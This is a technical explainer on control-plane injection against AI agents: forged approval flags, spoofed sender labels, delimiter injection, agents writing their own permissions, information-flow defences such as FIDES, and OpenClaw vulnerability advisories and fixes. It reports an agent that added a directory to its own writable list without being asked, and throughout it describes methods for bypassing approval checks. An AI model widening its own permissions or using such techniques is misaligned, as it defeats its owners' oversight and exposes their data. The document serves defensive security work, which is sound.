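# Control-plane injection: attacks on the safety flags and metadata of AI agents

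## What counts as control data in an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send email, run commands, edit files or use websites. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's input, runs the tools and enforces the owner's limits. Both the model and the harness rely on small pieces of stored information to determine what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. Examples include a flag showing that a person has approved a command, a list of folders the agent may write to, and the name of a message's sender. Control-plane injection is an attack in which untrusted input (anything an outsider can write that reaches the agent) sets, forges or changes one of these values, so that a safeguard turns off or gives the wrong result.

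The term "control plane" comes from networking. In a router, the control plane determines where traffic should go, and the data plane moves it. In an agent, the control plane consists of approval marks, permissions and sender names, while the data plane consists of the emails, web pages and files the agent works on.

Control data is vulnerable when it shares a channel with ordinary content. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how AT&T pay phones in the 1960s gave free calls to anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into them, because the network's commands and the callers' voices shared a line. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained as long as the line carried both. Language models have a similar weakness because instructions, labels and outsiders' text all reach the model as one stream of tokens.

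### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In an office email assistant, for example, the harness starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and sets rules. It adds the user's request, such as "see whether any colleague needs a document, and send it", and passes the whole text to the model. The model produces either a final answer to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, such as "read the inbox". The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the harness parses the call, checks it against the permissions, runs it and appends the result to the text. The harness then passes the longer text back to the model, and the loop repeats until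 the model gives a final answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. At every step, Codex re-sends the conversation, including each earlier tool call and its output, which are linked by a shared identifier. The model's record of its own past actions is therefore text in its input. Each item in that input also has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

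Codex also adds a message with the developer role to the conversation, telling the model which folders it may write to and when it must ask before running a command. If the user changes the approval mode partway through, the harness appends a new message of the same kind. A single permission can therefore exist both as a value that the harness's code checks and as a sentence that the model reads, and an attacker may target either copy. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to the kernel of an operating system and the model to an untrusted user whose requests the kernel can refuse. On that comparison, the sentence is much weaker than the value, and they point out that later text in the conversation can override safety guidance that only the model interprets.

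### Control fields and content

A control field is a value that the harness or the model uses to decide what is allowed or whom to trust. Content is the material the agent processes, such as the text of an email or the code in a file. Both can have the same format, so the distinction depends on how a value is used. The word "approved" is content in a message about next year's budget, but it is a control field when the harness checks it before allowing a file to be sent outside the organization.

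*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, and untrusted data, which an attacker can control directly or indirectly. It counts an email's sender address, message ID and field names as trusted, and its subject and body as untrusted. This classifies a value by who writes it, whereas a control field is defined by what its value is used for. A pipeline is in danger when a value that outsiders can write steers a decision. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) requires that users, administrators and developers set the policy, and that external content cannot expand permissions by itself.

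Control fields come in roughly four kinds. Approval flags record that a person or a check has approved something, or they turn off approval requests altogether, as an "auto-approve" setting does. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a tool call that no rule permits in advance pauses at a prompt, and the answer decides whether it runs.

Permission settings outlast any one decision. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of permission rule in Claude Code. An "allow" rule runs a matching call without a prompt, an "ask" rule always prompts, and a "deny" rule blocks the call even if an allow rule also matches. Claude Code's strict sandbox, which confines the commands that the agent runs, takes its file limits from the same deny rules, so two safeguards can depend on one line in a settings file. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain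 and Mahmud, 2026) sorts the settings of another harness, Dispach, more finely. Capability fields cover what the agent can do, such as which tools it has. Scope fields cover where it may write and who may reach it. Gate fields control the enforcement itself, such as the list of forbidden commands. Dispach lets the agent change its capability fields but not its scope or gate fields, at least through the configuration tool.

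An approval can also change an agent's permissions. Fei and colleagues found that a reply to one Claude Code prompt could include an update that deleted a deny rule, so anyone authorized to answer a single prompt could change the rules for every later one.

Provenance labels give the origin of a piece of data: an email's sender, the word "maintainer" beside a comment on a software project, or a "trusted" mark on a document. Message roles are also provenance labels. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 harnesses and found no uniform practice in assigning roles. They count tool output as a fifth role, the lowest. Because the harness assigns the role and the text itself doesn't determine it, two harnesses may rank the same file differently.

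Records of past tool calls are also control data. If the history shows that the agent has already inspected a code change and found it harmless, the model may not inspect it again, so a forged entry can prevent the change from being inspected at all.

Some values fit none of these neatly. A web agent gives each button on a page a numbered tag, which determines which button a click lands on but not whether the click is allowed. Choi and colleagues still treat such identifiers as trusted data, with good reason, since a forged tag can turn a permitted click into a purchase.

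### The email assistant's record

Suppose the office assistant stores each incoming message as a record with five fields. This invented example is simpler than a real mail system.

| Field | Value for a stranger's email | Use | Rightful writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sender | the stranger's address | tells the model who wrote the message | mail service |
| source | external | separates outside mail from the firm's own | harness |
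| tainted | true | holds back risky actions while an outsider's text may be influencing them | harness |
| approved | false | shows whether the owner has cleared the action | harness, after the owner agrees |
| body | free text | none; this is the content | anyone |

The `sender` and `source` fields are provenance labels, and `approved` is an approval flag. The `tainted` field records where data came from and also keeps a safeguard in force. Permission settings, such as the list of people the assistant may send files to, are stored outside the record in a configuration file, and the harness keeps the history of tool calls separately.

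An outsider who sends a message controls its subject line as well as its body, and in many systems the display name too. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case study by Shapira and colleagues in which an impostor changed a display name, moved to a different channel and gained full control of an agent's identity and governance. If the harness fills the sender field from a name that anyone can choose, an attacker can impersonate someone just by choosing their name.

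### Three ways to reach the other fields

Suppose the outsider wants the assistant to forward a confidential contract, but the harness forwards a file only if `approved` is true.

The outsider can supply the field in a request. Say the assistant also takes messages through a web form that is supposed to submit only a body. The outsider adds an "approved" field set to true, and careless code copies everything it receives into the record. The check later reads "true" and the contract goes out, without any mistake by a language model. GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026) describes a flaw of this type in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A client of its gateway, the component that relays requests, could add internal control fields to a call's parameters and so run commands on a connected machine without approval. The client had to log in first, so this attack required more access than a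 stranger with an email account would have.

Alternatively, the outsider can get the agent to write the field. The assistant may have a tool for updating records or its own settings, and instructions in an email can lead the model to use it. The harness makes the change with the agent's authority, and the record then looks the same as if the owner had clicked "approve". In OpenClaw, too, the agent could silently turn off approval for commands through a configuration function, according to GitLab's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026).

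Agents sometimes change their own permissions with no attacker present. Hossain and Mahmud began their work after a user asked an agent to create a file in the home directory. The agent had no permission to write there, so it added the directory to its own list of writable locations and wrote the file, though nobody had asked it to widen its permissions. An outsider could exploit the same behavior by requesting an outcome that requires changing a setting, without mentioning the setting.

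The remaining way is to make the model misread the body as the field, without changing anything in storage. The harness turns the record into text before the model reads it, using quotation marks, brackets or line breaks to show where each field begins and ends. The outsider writes a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, which names a colleague as the sender. An ordinary parser would keep all of this inside the body, but the model may see two emails, one of them from the colleague.

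Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection (a delimiter is a character sequence that separates one part of the data from the next). Older attacks on databases and web pages also insert delimiters, but a deterministic parser reads those, so they must match the expected syntax exactly. A model interprets text probabilistically, so a rough imitation can work. Escaping, the standard way to mark a quotation mark as plain text, does not reliably stop the model from misreading it as a delimiter.

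What the outsider gains depends on whether code or the model makes the decision. A value that the outsider supplied or the agent wrote defeats a check in code, because the value the code reads has actually changed. If the model only misreads the body, the stored approved field is still false, and a harness that checks it will still block the action. But the forged sender is enough if the only safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to act only on colleagues' requests.

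### The difference from instruction injection

In instruction injection, the model takes text in untrusted input for an order and follows it. The stranger's email tells the assistant to drop its task and forward the contract, and the assistant does so. Choi and colleagues set this beside agent data injection (ADI), their name for attacks in which the model takes untrusted text for trusted data. Write I for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, with a plus sign where one text sits inside another:

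- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker can only add text to untrusted data. The right-hand sides differ because the model responds as if that text were part of the instructions in one case and part of the trusted data in the other. After an instruction injection, the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's, whereas after ADI it continues the user's task but gets the facts wrong. This is why several defences that stopped planted instructions did poorly against planted data in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

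Not every planted falsehood is an attack on control fields. *SPA* (2026) notes that an attacker can redirect a payment to an account the attacker chose while the agent follows exactly the steps the user intended. If the account number is in the text of an invoice, it is false content. The attack becomes control-plane injection when the attacker also forges the label that identifies the invoice as coming from the real supplier.

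In practice attackers combine injected instructions with tampering with control data. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001* concerns a version of OpenClaw in which a model following injected instructions, with access to an owner-only tool, could save changes to the sandbox policy, the gateway's authentication and other protected settings. Those changes outlasted the injected instructions. Li and colleagues describe a chain in which text from a web page causes the agent to copy it into a memory file, which the harness later loads with a higher role label than web content would get. The label can also come first. For example, a developer tells a coding agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, an outsider posts a comment with a forged maintainer label, and the agent runs the command in the comment because of the label.

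### What authors call these attacks

"Control-plane injection" is not an established term. When "control plane" appears in writing about agents, it tends to mean the protective mechanisms themselves. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses it for the code that enforces permissions around a coding agent, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) uses it for approval and audit logging that run separately from the model.

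These attacks go by several narrower names. "Agent data injection" covers only misreading. "Control-field smuggling" refers to extra fields in a request. The term comes from the longer text of the first OpenClaw advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58*. The fix forwards only parameters on an allowlist, a list of what is permitted. The other OpenClaw advisory, titled "Agentic Consent Bypass", describes an agent that switches off its own approval prompt. Li and colleagues use "context privilege escalation" for cases where an outsider's text moves into a more trusted role or a longer-lived file.

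Configuration tampering is the loosest of these labels. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, includes disabling settings that require human oversight. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, uses "Tampering" for payloads that rewrite security-sensitive configuration or add the attacker to a list of trusted parties. It also applies the term to replacing encryption keys, which are well outside the agent's own controls. On the defensive side, *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-band metadata" for control information that travels through channels the agent can neither see nor bypass.

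## Theory: why untrusted input must not set a safety decision

An outsider who gets the email assistant's `approved` field set to true doesn't need to take over its code, because the code runs as written and makes the wrong decision from a false value. Ordinary servers had this weakness long before AI agents existed, and most of the principles that explain it date from the 1970s.

### Corrupted decisions in ordinary software

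In the early 2000s, attackers who found a memory error in a server usually overwrote a return address or a function pointer. These values determine which code the processor runs next, so attackers could make the server run their own code. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, asked whether attackers could do as much damage without diverting the program. They used known flaws in FTP, SSH, Telnet and web servers to change other values in memory. Each attack gave them the full privileges of the server process, the same privileges they would have gained by diverting the program.

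Chen and colleagues call return addresses and function pointers "control data", so a login flag counts as "non-control data". These terms can mislead readers who work on agents, where a flag like that is a control field.

The login flag belonged to an SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. The server kept a variable named `authenticated`, which started at zero and changed to one when a password or other credential passed. A loop asked for credentials until the variable was no longer zero, then opened a session. The function that received each packet had an arithmetic error, which an attacker could exploit with an oversized packet to overwrite a chosen place in memory. Chen and colleagues overwrote `authenticated`. The server then correctly rejected their password but did not reset the variable to zero, so the loop ended and they had a session as the administrator. They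 had switched off the server's checksum test for the demonstration because they had not worked out a valid checksum for the packet, but a public attack program already included that step.

Their other attacks changed values that have counterparts in an agent. In an FTP server, they replaced an ordinary user's stored ID with the administrator's, much as a forged sender field makes a stranger appear to be a colleague. In a web server, they changed a permission setting that specified the folder from which visitors could run programs. In another web server, they sent a harmless address and, after it passed the check, replaced it with a forbidden one before the server used it. An agent has the same weakness if a command can change after the owner approves it and before it runs.

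Memory protections that block injected code did not stop these attacks, because the attacks injected no code. Chen and colleagues expected attackers to turn to these methods once better defences prevented code hijacking. Twenty years later, Chong (2025) reports in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* that researchers have turned to them for that reason, and that there is still no adequate defence.

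The attacks took more work than code hijacking. Chen and colleagues had to learn how each server used its data, and they failed against the mail program Sendmail, which they knew less well. Few attackers would find this a lasting obstacle with an open-source harness, where anyone can look up the field names. The attacker also had to reach the flaw while the program still relied on the stored value. Setting `authenticated` back to zero on every pass through the loop would have stopped the SSH attack. An approval that expires after one tool call limits the attacker's opportunity in the same way.

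In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) extend the comparison to agents, likening planted instructions to injected code and planted data to attacks that change only a program's data. The comparison is imperfect because an analyst can trace which inputs reach a given variable in ordinary code, whereas any part of a language model's input may affect any part of its output.

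### The check and whatever can write to it

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with a similar problem for the US Air Force. People with different security clearances wanted to share one computer, and a malicious user might write a program that changed the operating system and suspended its controls. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

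The code that reads `approved` before the assistant forwards a file is a small reference monitor. If the model can write that field through a tool, the monitor is no longer tamper-proof, even though its code is intact. Anderson added that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. By that reasoning, a model that can set `approved` must meet those standards too, but nobody can analyze a large language model completely. Anderson criticized a commercial operating system of the time on similar grounds, because its supervisor program ran with memory checks suspended and contained at least 200,000 instructions.

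Using a second model as the monitor doesn't solve this. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that if a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. They also explain why it can be hard to decide where to place the check. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is of little use because the same click might open a menu or pay a bill. One system they describe, ceLLMate, checks the web requests that result from the clicks, whose purpose is easier to recognize.

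Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *Basic Principles of Information Protection* (1975) apply to the fields a safety check relies on. "Complete mediation" requires a system to check every access for authority. To do this, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and a forged sender defeats that identification. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. "Least privilege" gives each program only the permissions its job requires, so an assistant that never needs to edit its own settings should have no tool for doing so.

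They also ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. To answer that, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. The Claude Code prompt whose answer could also delete a deny rule fails this test.

### The rule and its exception

These principles lead to a condition on the harness's decisions. Let t be the trusted input, such as the owner's settings and the sender address that the mail service has verified. Let u be the untrusted input, such as the body of a stranger's email. For one particular action, let c(t, u) be the harness's decision to allow it, ask the owner, or block it. The basic rule is:

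- c(t, u) = c(t, u′) for every t, u and u′

If the trusted input stays the same, no change to the untrusted input may change the decision about a particular action. An email may lead the assistant to propose a different action, such as looking up a contract instead of a calendar entry, but it must not change the answer to a question like "may the assistant send this contract to this address?"

The rule above is a kind of noninterference, which usually requires that what an observer sees does not depend on secrets. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strong a requirement for the whole behavior of a useful agent. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free, which violates noninterference. This rule is weaker because it restricts only the permission decision, so the rest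 of the agent's behavior can still depend on what it reads.

Even so, the basic rule is too strict for some safety flags. A malware verdict has to depend on the file, and the assistant's `tainted` field has to change when outside text arrives. The exception is that untrusted input may tighten a restriction but never loosen it. Put the decisions in order, block < ask < allow, and let b(t) be the decision that follows from trusted input alone. The weaker rule is:

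- c(t, u) ≤ b(t) for every t and u

A harness can guarantee this by computing c(t, u) = min(b(t), s(t, u)), where s is the verdict of a scanner or another model. Suppose the owner's settings require asking before any file leaves the firm, so b is "ask". If the scanner finds malware and returns "block", c is "block". If it finds nothing and returns "allow", c is still "ask". Even an attacker who completely fools the scanner gets no more than the owner's settings already permit.

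That protection depends on b being acceptable without the scanner. Many firms instead hold every attachment until a scanner clears it. In that setup, b is "block" and a clean verdict loosens it, which the tighten-only rule forbids. A firm can still choose this setup, but it then gives the scanner authority to lift a restriction, so a scanner error becomes a security failure.

The source of b needs the same care. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents whose permissions depend on the current task, so that a request to comment on a software issue gives access only to that issue's comment box. If a model works out the permissions for the next task while a stranger's text is still in its conversation, the stranger can influence b, making the supposedly trusted part of the formula wrong even though the formula looks sound.

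Tightening must also last, because if one email sets `tainted` to true and the next can clear it, the attacker only has to send two emails. Dongol used the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant to prove a related result for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. The proof compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows injected instructions. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the real agent leaks nothing that the reference agent would not. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It considers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, so it does not rule out an injection that makes the agent delete a file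 without revealing anything.

The timing of the withdrawal also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, so the model can send the secret before the tool is gone. Even if the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it may already have private data in memory that it could send between reading the email and losing the tool.

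The drawback is that an attacker can now trigger needless blocks. Someone could fill an email with text that resembles malware, and the assistant would refuse to handle a message its owner wanted. An agent that loses its sending tool when it reads an email also can't reply to that email. Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use as a security violation, alongside the unauthorized release and modification of information. They still prefer mechanisms that refuse by default, partly because people notice a wrong refusal quickly but may not notice a wrong permission in normal use. I find that persuasive for forwarding contracts, but much less so for an agent that handles emergency calls, where a refusal may do more harm than a leak.

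### Integrity labels and endorsement

To apply the rule, the harness must know which values an outsider could have influenced. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, developed for military computers in the 1970s, gives programs and files integrity levels for this purpose. In its strict version, a program may read only from its own level or higher and write only to its own level or lower. In the low-water-mark version, the program may read anything, but its level falls to the lowest level it has read. The ring policy, a third version, lets a program read anything and keep its level.

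According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy relies on the program to process bad input correctly, while the low-water-mark version assumes that the input may contaminate the program. The second assumption is necessary for a language model that sometimes follows a stranger's instructions. The strict version would also be safe, but it would prevent a trusted assistant from ever reading a stranger's email.

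With just two labels, trusted and untrusted, the low-water-mark idea becomes a short rule: a result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. The email assistant would apply it like this:

1. The owner asks the assistant to see whether any colleague needs a document and to send it. The harness labels the request trusted.
2. The assistant reads a stranger's email. The harness labels `sender` and `source` trusted, because the mail service and the harness wrote them, and labels `body` untrusted.
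3. The harness adds the whole record to the conversation. The conversation now has an untrusted part, so its label becomes untrusted.
4. The model proposes to send a contract to the stranger. The whole conversation could have influenced this proposal, so it is untrusted too.
5. The harness requires a trusted label before it sends a file outside the firm. It refuses the call or asks the owner.

The same labels protect the `approved` field against each way of reaching it. If an outsider submits the field through a web form, it arrives labeled untrusted and the check ignores it. If the email leads the agent to write the field, the write is an untrusted action and the harness refuses it. If the model mistakes the email body for a message from a colleague, its proposal is still labeled untrusted, because the label doesn't depend on how the model interprets the email.

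Only endorsement, a deliberate and authorized step, can raise a label. Here the owner might check the file and the recipient, then agree to send it. The harness then treats that one call as trusted, while the conversation stays untrusted. The owner should see the call's actual arguments, because the model's summary of them would also be untrusted.

The scope of an endorsement makes a large difference. In Dongol's example, Alice approves a reply that her agent is about to send. In one design, her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An attacker's email makes the model send her private data just after she approves, and the monitor lets it through. The injected message also uses up the approval, so Alice's own reply never goes out. In the other design, she approves the exact arguments, and the monitor rejects any message that differs from her reply. This design still has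 a small leak. If the private data happens to equal the reply, the message leaves one step early, and an attacker who can time it learns that the two match.

### FIDES and the problem of spreading taint

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built these ideas into FIDES, an agent design at Microsoft. Each tool result carries labels in a metadata field, for the whole result or its separate parts. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The model's answer takes on the labels of everything in its input, since nobody can trace precisely which parts the model used.

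Before each tool call, the harness uses ordinary code to check the call against a policy. For a consequential action, the call and all its arguments must be trusted. For an action that sends data, every recipient must have permission to read that data. The confidentiality check alone would limit what an injected call could disclose, but it would not prevent the call.

FIDES treats the owner's messages, the agent's configuration and the tool descriptions as trusted from the start. It also depends on tools to label their results correctly. If a mail tool labels a message trusted because the display name matches a colleague's, every later check will rely on a false label. Labels are control fields too, so they also need protection from untrusted input.

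A more practical objection is that strict labels soon mark everything as untrusted. One newsletter in the inbox makes the whole conversation untrusted, after which the assistant can take no consequential action. Biba's low-water-mark version had the same problem, because a program that read one untrusted file could no longer write to important ones until it restarted. The harness could instead ask the owner about every action, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent questions lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without looking.

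To keep untrusted data hidden from the model, FIDES stores any tool result that is less trusted than the conversation in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the three latest emails to someone on Slack. The model can choose the tool and the recipient from the request alone, and it passes the variable as the message. The harness inserts the emails' text when it makes the call. The policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. Kim and colleagues similarly replace untrusted data with an identifier, and CaMeL, another design, also separates untrusted content from the part of the agent that plans tool calls.

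Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For a summary, FIDES can pass the emails to an isolated model that has no tools and store its answer in a new variable. An injected instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient. A request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is harder because the agent can't know what to do until it has read the list. If the planning model reads the list directly, the conversation becomes untrusted again.

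For such cases, FIDES offers typed extraction, in which the isolated model must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may endorse it for use in a consequential action. This works well when both answers lead to harmless results, such as filing an email in one of two folders, but it's a poor way to fill in a safety flag. If the question is "did the owner approve this?", the attacker only needs to control that one bit, and the untrusted email would still be setting c(t, u).

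The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is also narrower than noninterference. It covers only secrecy, and only direct flows of data, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. They chose this limit because full noninterference would in effect forbid any call with publicly visible results once the agent had read something secret.

Labels also can't protect a user who tells an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs its commands, as the user asked. A label can identify the commands as coming from an untrusted page, but someone still has to decide whether the user's request endorsed them.

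### Where these failures fit among known software weaknesses

MITRE, which publishes the catalogue of attack techniques, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of recurring mistakes in software and hardware. The CWE has no single class for control-plane injection, but four of its classes together cover most of it.

| Class | Definition in brief | Example in the email assistant |
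|---|---|---|
| CWE-642, External Control of Critical State Data | The product keeps security-critical state where unauthorized actors can reach it | An outsider can edit the stored `approved` field |
| CWE-807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision | A protection mechanism relies on an input that an untrusted actor can change to bypass it | The harness treats a chosen display name as proof of identity |
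| CWE-15, External Control of System or Configuration Setting | A user can control a system setting or configuration element from outside | An outsider's request changes the list of permitted recipients |
| CWE-915, Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes | The product lets input specify which fields of an object to set, without properly limiting them | A web form that should accept only `body` also accepts `approved` |

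One attack can involve several of these weaknesses. The web form falls under CWE-915 when it copies the extra field into the record, and under CWE-807 when the harness later relies on that field. MITRE's *CWE-642* is a "class", the catalogue's term for a weakness described without reference to a particular language or technology, so it extends easily to agents. Y-Security's *CWE-642*, a copy of MITRE's longer description, lists places where such state may be exposed, including input parameters, database records and settings files.

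A flaw in html-janitor, a module that cleans up web-page code, is a close precedent from software with no language model. According to GCVE's *CWE 642*, users could control the module's `_sanitized` variable and so bypass the cleaning. That variable did the same job as an agent's `approved` field.

These CWE categories fit least well when a model misreads text in an email's body as a sender field. CWE-642 doesn't apply because nothing in storage has changed. CWE-807 is closer if a protection depends on how the model reads the email, though its usual examples are values that code checks, such as cookies.

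The standard remedies also need some adjustment for agents. GCVE's *External Control of Critical State Data* recommends keeping state only on the server, where users can't reach it. An agent's tools, though, often run on that same server with the harness's authority. Moving the `approved` flag there stops an outsider from submitting it in a form, but the agent can still change it on the outsider's behalf unless the harness also refuses the agent's writes to that flag.

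## Vulnerability reports: approval flags and trust markers accepted from the request

The email assistant's `approved` field was an invented example, but vulnerability reports show that developers have made the same mistake in released agent software. A report usually consists of an advisory, often written by the software's maintainers, and a numbered record in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Together they give the affected versions, the cause, the access an attacker needed and the version that fixed the problem. There is little reason to doubt that a flaw existed when the maintainers have acknowledged and fixed it.

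Vulnerability reports don't show how common these flaws are, because each covers one product and nobody publishes an advisory about a harness found to be sound. Maintainers also choose what to treat as a vulnerability. For example, OpenClaw's developers take no action on reports of attacks that rely only on injected instructions and don't bypass a policy, login or sandbox, according to the project's *Security trust model*. Such attacks could be frequent without producing an advisory.

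Reports contain even less about real attacks. The main case is CVE-2026-28466, a flaw in OpenClaw. Its official record, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026), includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which entered "none" under exploitation on 9 March 2026. By then attackers could have been studying the fix for three weeks, and some may have used the flaw without anyone noticing. The record also rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the current version of the standard severity scale and 9.9 on an older one. Those scores estimate how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, so they would be the same if nobody had ever tried. NVD's *CVE-2026-28466 Detail*, the US government's page on the flaw, repeats the 9.4 but credits it to VulnCheck and adds no assessment of its own, so it isn't independent evidence of the flaw's severity.

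### An approval supplied by the caller

OpenClaw splits its work between a gateway, which receives requests, and nodes, which are the computers that run commands. An owner can require a person's approval before a node runs anything. In versions before 2026.2.14, a caller could get around that requirement, as GitHub's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026) explains:

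1. A client asked the gateway to run a command on a node and sent a set of parameters with the request.
2. The gateway forwarded the parameters to the node without removing the fields that OpenClaw used internally to record approvals.
3. The node looked at those fields. If `approved` was true, or if a related field held a decision, the node skipped the approval step and ran the command.

The node could not distinguish between an `approved` field that the gateway had added after a person agreed and one that the caller had included in the request.

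The attacker first had to log in to the gateway with either a leaked or shared gateway token or the token of a paired device that had `operator.write`. This permission lets a client send requests but does not by itself let it approve them. With either token, the attacker could run any command on every connected node that accepted remote commands, including developers' workstations and build and test servers.

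The flaw was arguably less serious than its score of 9.9 suggests. OpenClaw's trust model treats everyone who logs in to a gateway as a trusted operator, and its documented default now lets gateways and nodes run commands without approval prompts. Under that default, an attacker gains little by forging an approval. But the flaw was severe for owners who had turned approvals on or whose token had leaked, because the same trust model counts the node's own approvals as part of the real boundary on what a node may run.

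### Why the fix has four parts

Deleting the forged field would have stopped this attack, but GitHub lists four changes to the gateway, each of which addresses a problem that the others do not.

1. **The gateway strips approval fields from the caller's input.** A caller can still send `approved`, but the node never receives that copy. With this change alone, however, the node would have no way to learn about genuine approvals either.
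2. **The gateway puts the field back only if it finds a matching approval record.** The caller supplies the identifier of an earlier approval request. The gateway looks up that request in its own records and checks that its context matches the new one. The caller still supplies a value, but that value only points to a record that the caller can't write. Without the context check, a client could get approval for a harmless command and cite it when requesting a harmful one.
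3. **The gateway ties the record to the device that made the request.** An identifier is only a string, and another client might learn it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway broadcasts a notice whenever a command needs approval, so the identifier may not stay private. The gateway therefore rejects an approval that a different device tries to use. It recognizes the device across reconnections, so a client that loses its connection while the owner is deciding can still use the approval.
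4. **The gateway forwards only parameters on an allowlist.** Stripping works like a denylist, since it removes the fields that someone remembered to name. This flaw already involved two such fields. If a developer later adds a third and forgets to strip it, a denylist would let callers set it, whereas an allowlist drops it automatically.

In terms of the earlier rule, the approval used to come from u, the untrusted input, and now comes from t, the gateway's own records. Owners who could not upgrade immediately could instead block all remote commands at the gateway or on the node.

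The context check in the second step soon proved too loose. In versions up to 2026.2.25, a client could reuse an approval after changing the command's environment variables, according to OSV's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026). Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts. Some can make it launch another program, so changing them can change what the same command does. The next version compared the full command, the working directory, the agent and session, and a fingerprint of the environment. It also refused to run the command if any of that information was missing. Earlier code had accepted approvals in an older format that weren't tied to all of these details, which gave an attacker a way to avoid the comparison.

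This second flaw, CVE-2026-32058, was much less serious. The attacker needed an approval identifier from the same context, and the owner had to be relying on approvals to keep commands unchanged, which the advisory describes as uncommon. Still, it shows that a rule requiring a request to match its approval is vague unless it specifies what must match.

### An approval from a more privileged internal client

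An attacker may not need to forge the field if another part of the software will write a genuine approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) describes this problem in OpenClaw before version 2026.2.2. The function that approves or denies a waiting command correctly enforced the `operator.approvals` permission when a client called it directly. But a client could also send a chat message containing the built-in command `/approve`. The chat code then called the function through an internal gateway client that had more privileges than the sender, so the function accepted the call.

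A client with only `operator.write` could therefore approve or deny waiting commands. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its high authority on behalf of someone with less. The permission check ran, but on the internal client's permission instead of the sender's.

The record matching that OpenClaw added later in February would not have caught this, because `/approve` produced a valid approval. A system that verifies approval records also has to control who can create them, or a client might request a command and then approve it itself.

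As with the first flaw, the attacker had to be logged in. According to the advisory text reproduced by the security company Miggo, the flaw matters mainly where several clients hold tokens with deliberately different permissions. An owner who is the only user faces less risk, since the same person would make and approve the request.

GitLab's page gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, while OSV's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) gives 8.1. The scores differ because VulnCheck revised its assessment, according to the change history at NVD (2026). It first scored the flaw as one that needed no login and could expose confidential data, then withdrew both assumptions the next day. GitLab was still showing the old score in May. Anyone relying on that score alone would have overestimated the flaw, even though the description beside the score said that the client had to authenticate.
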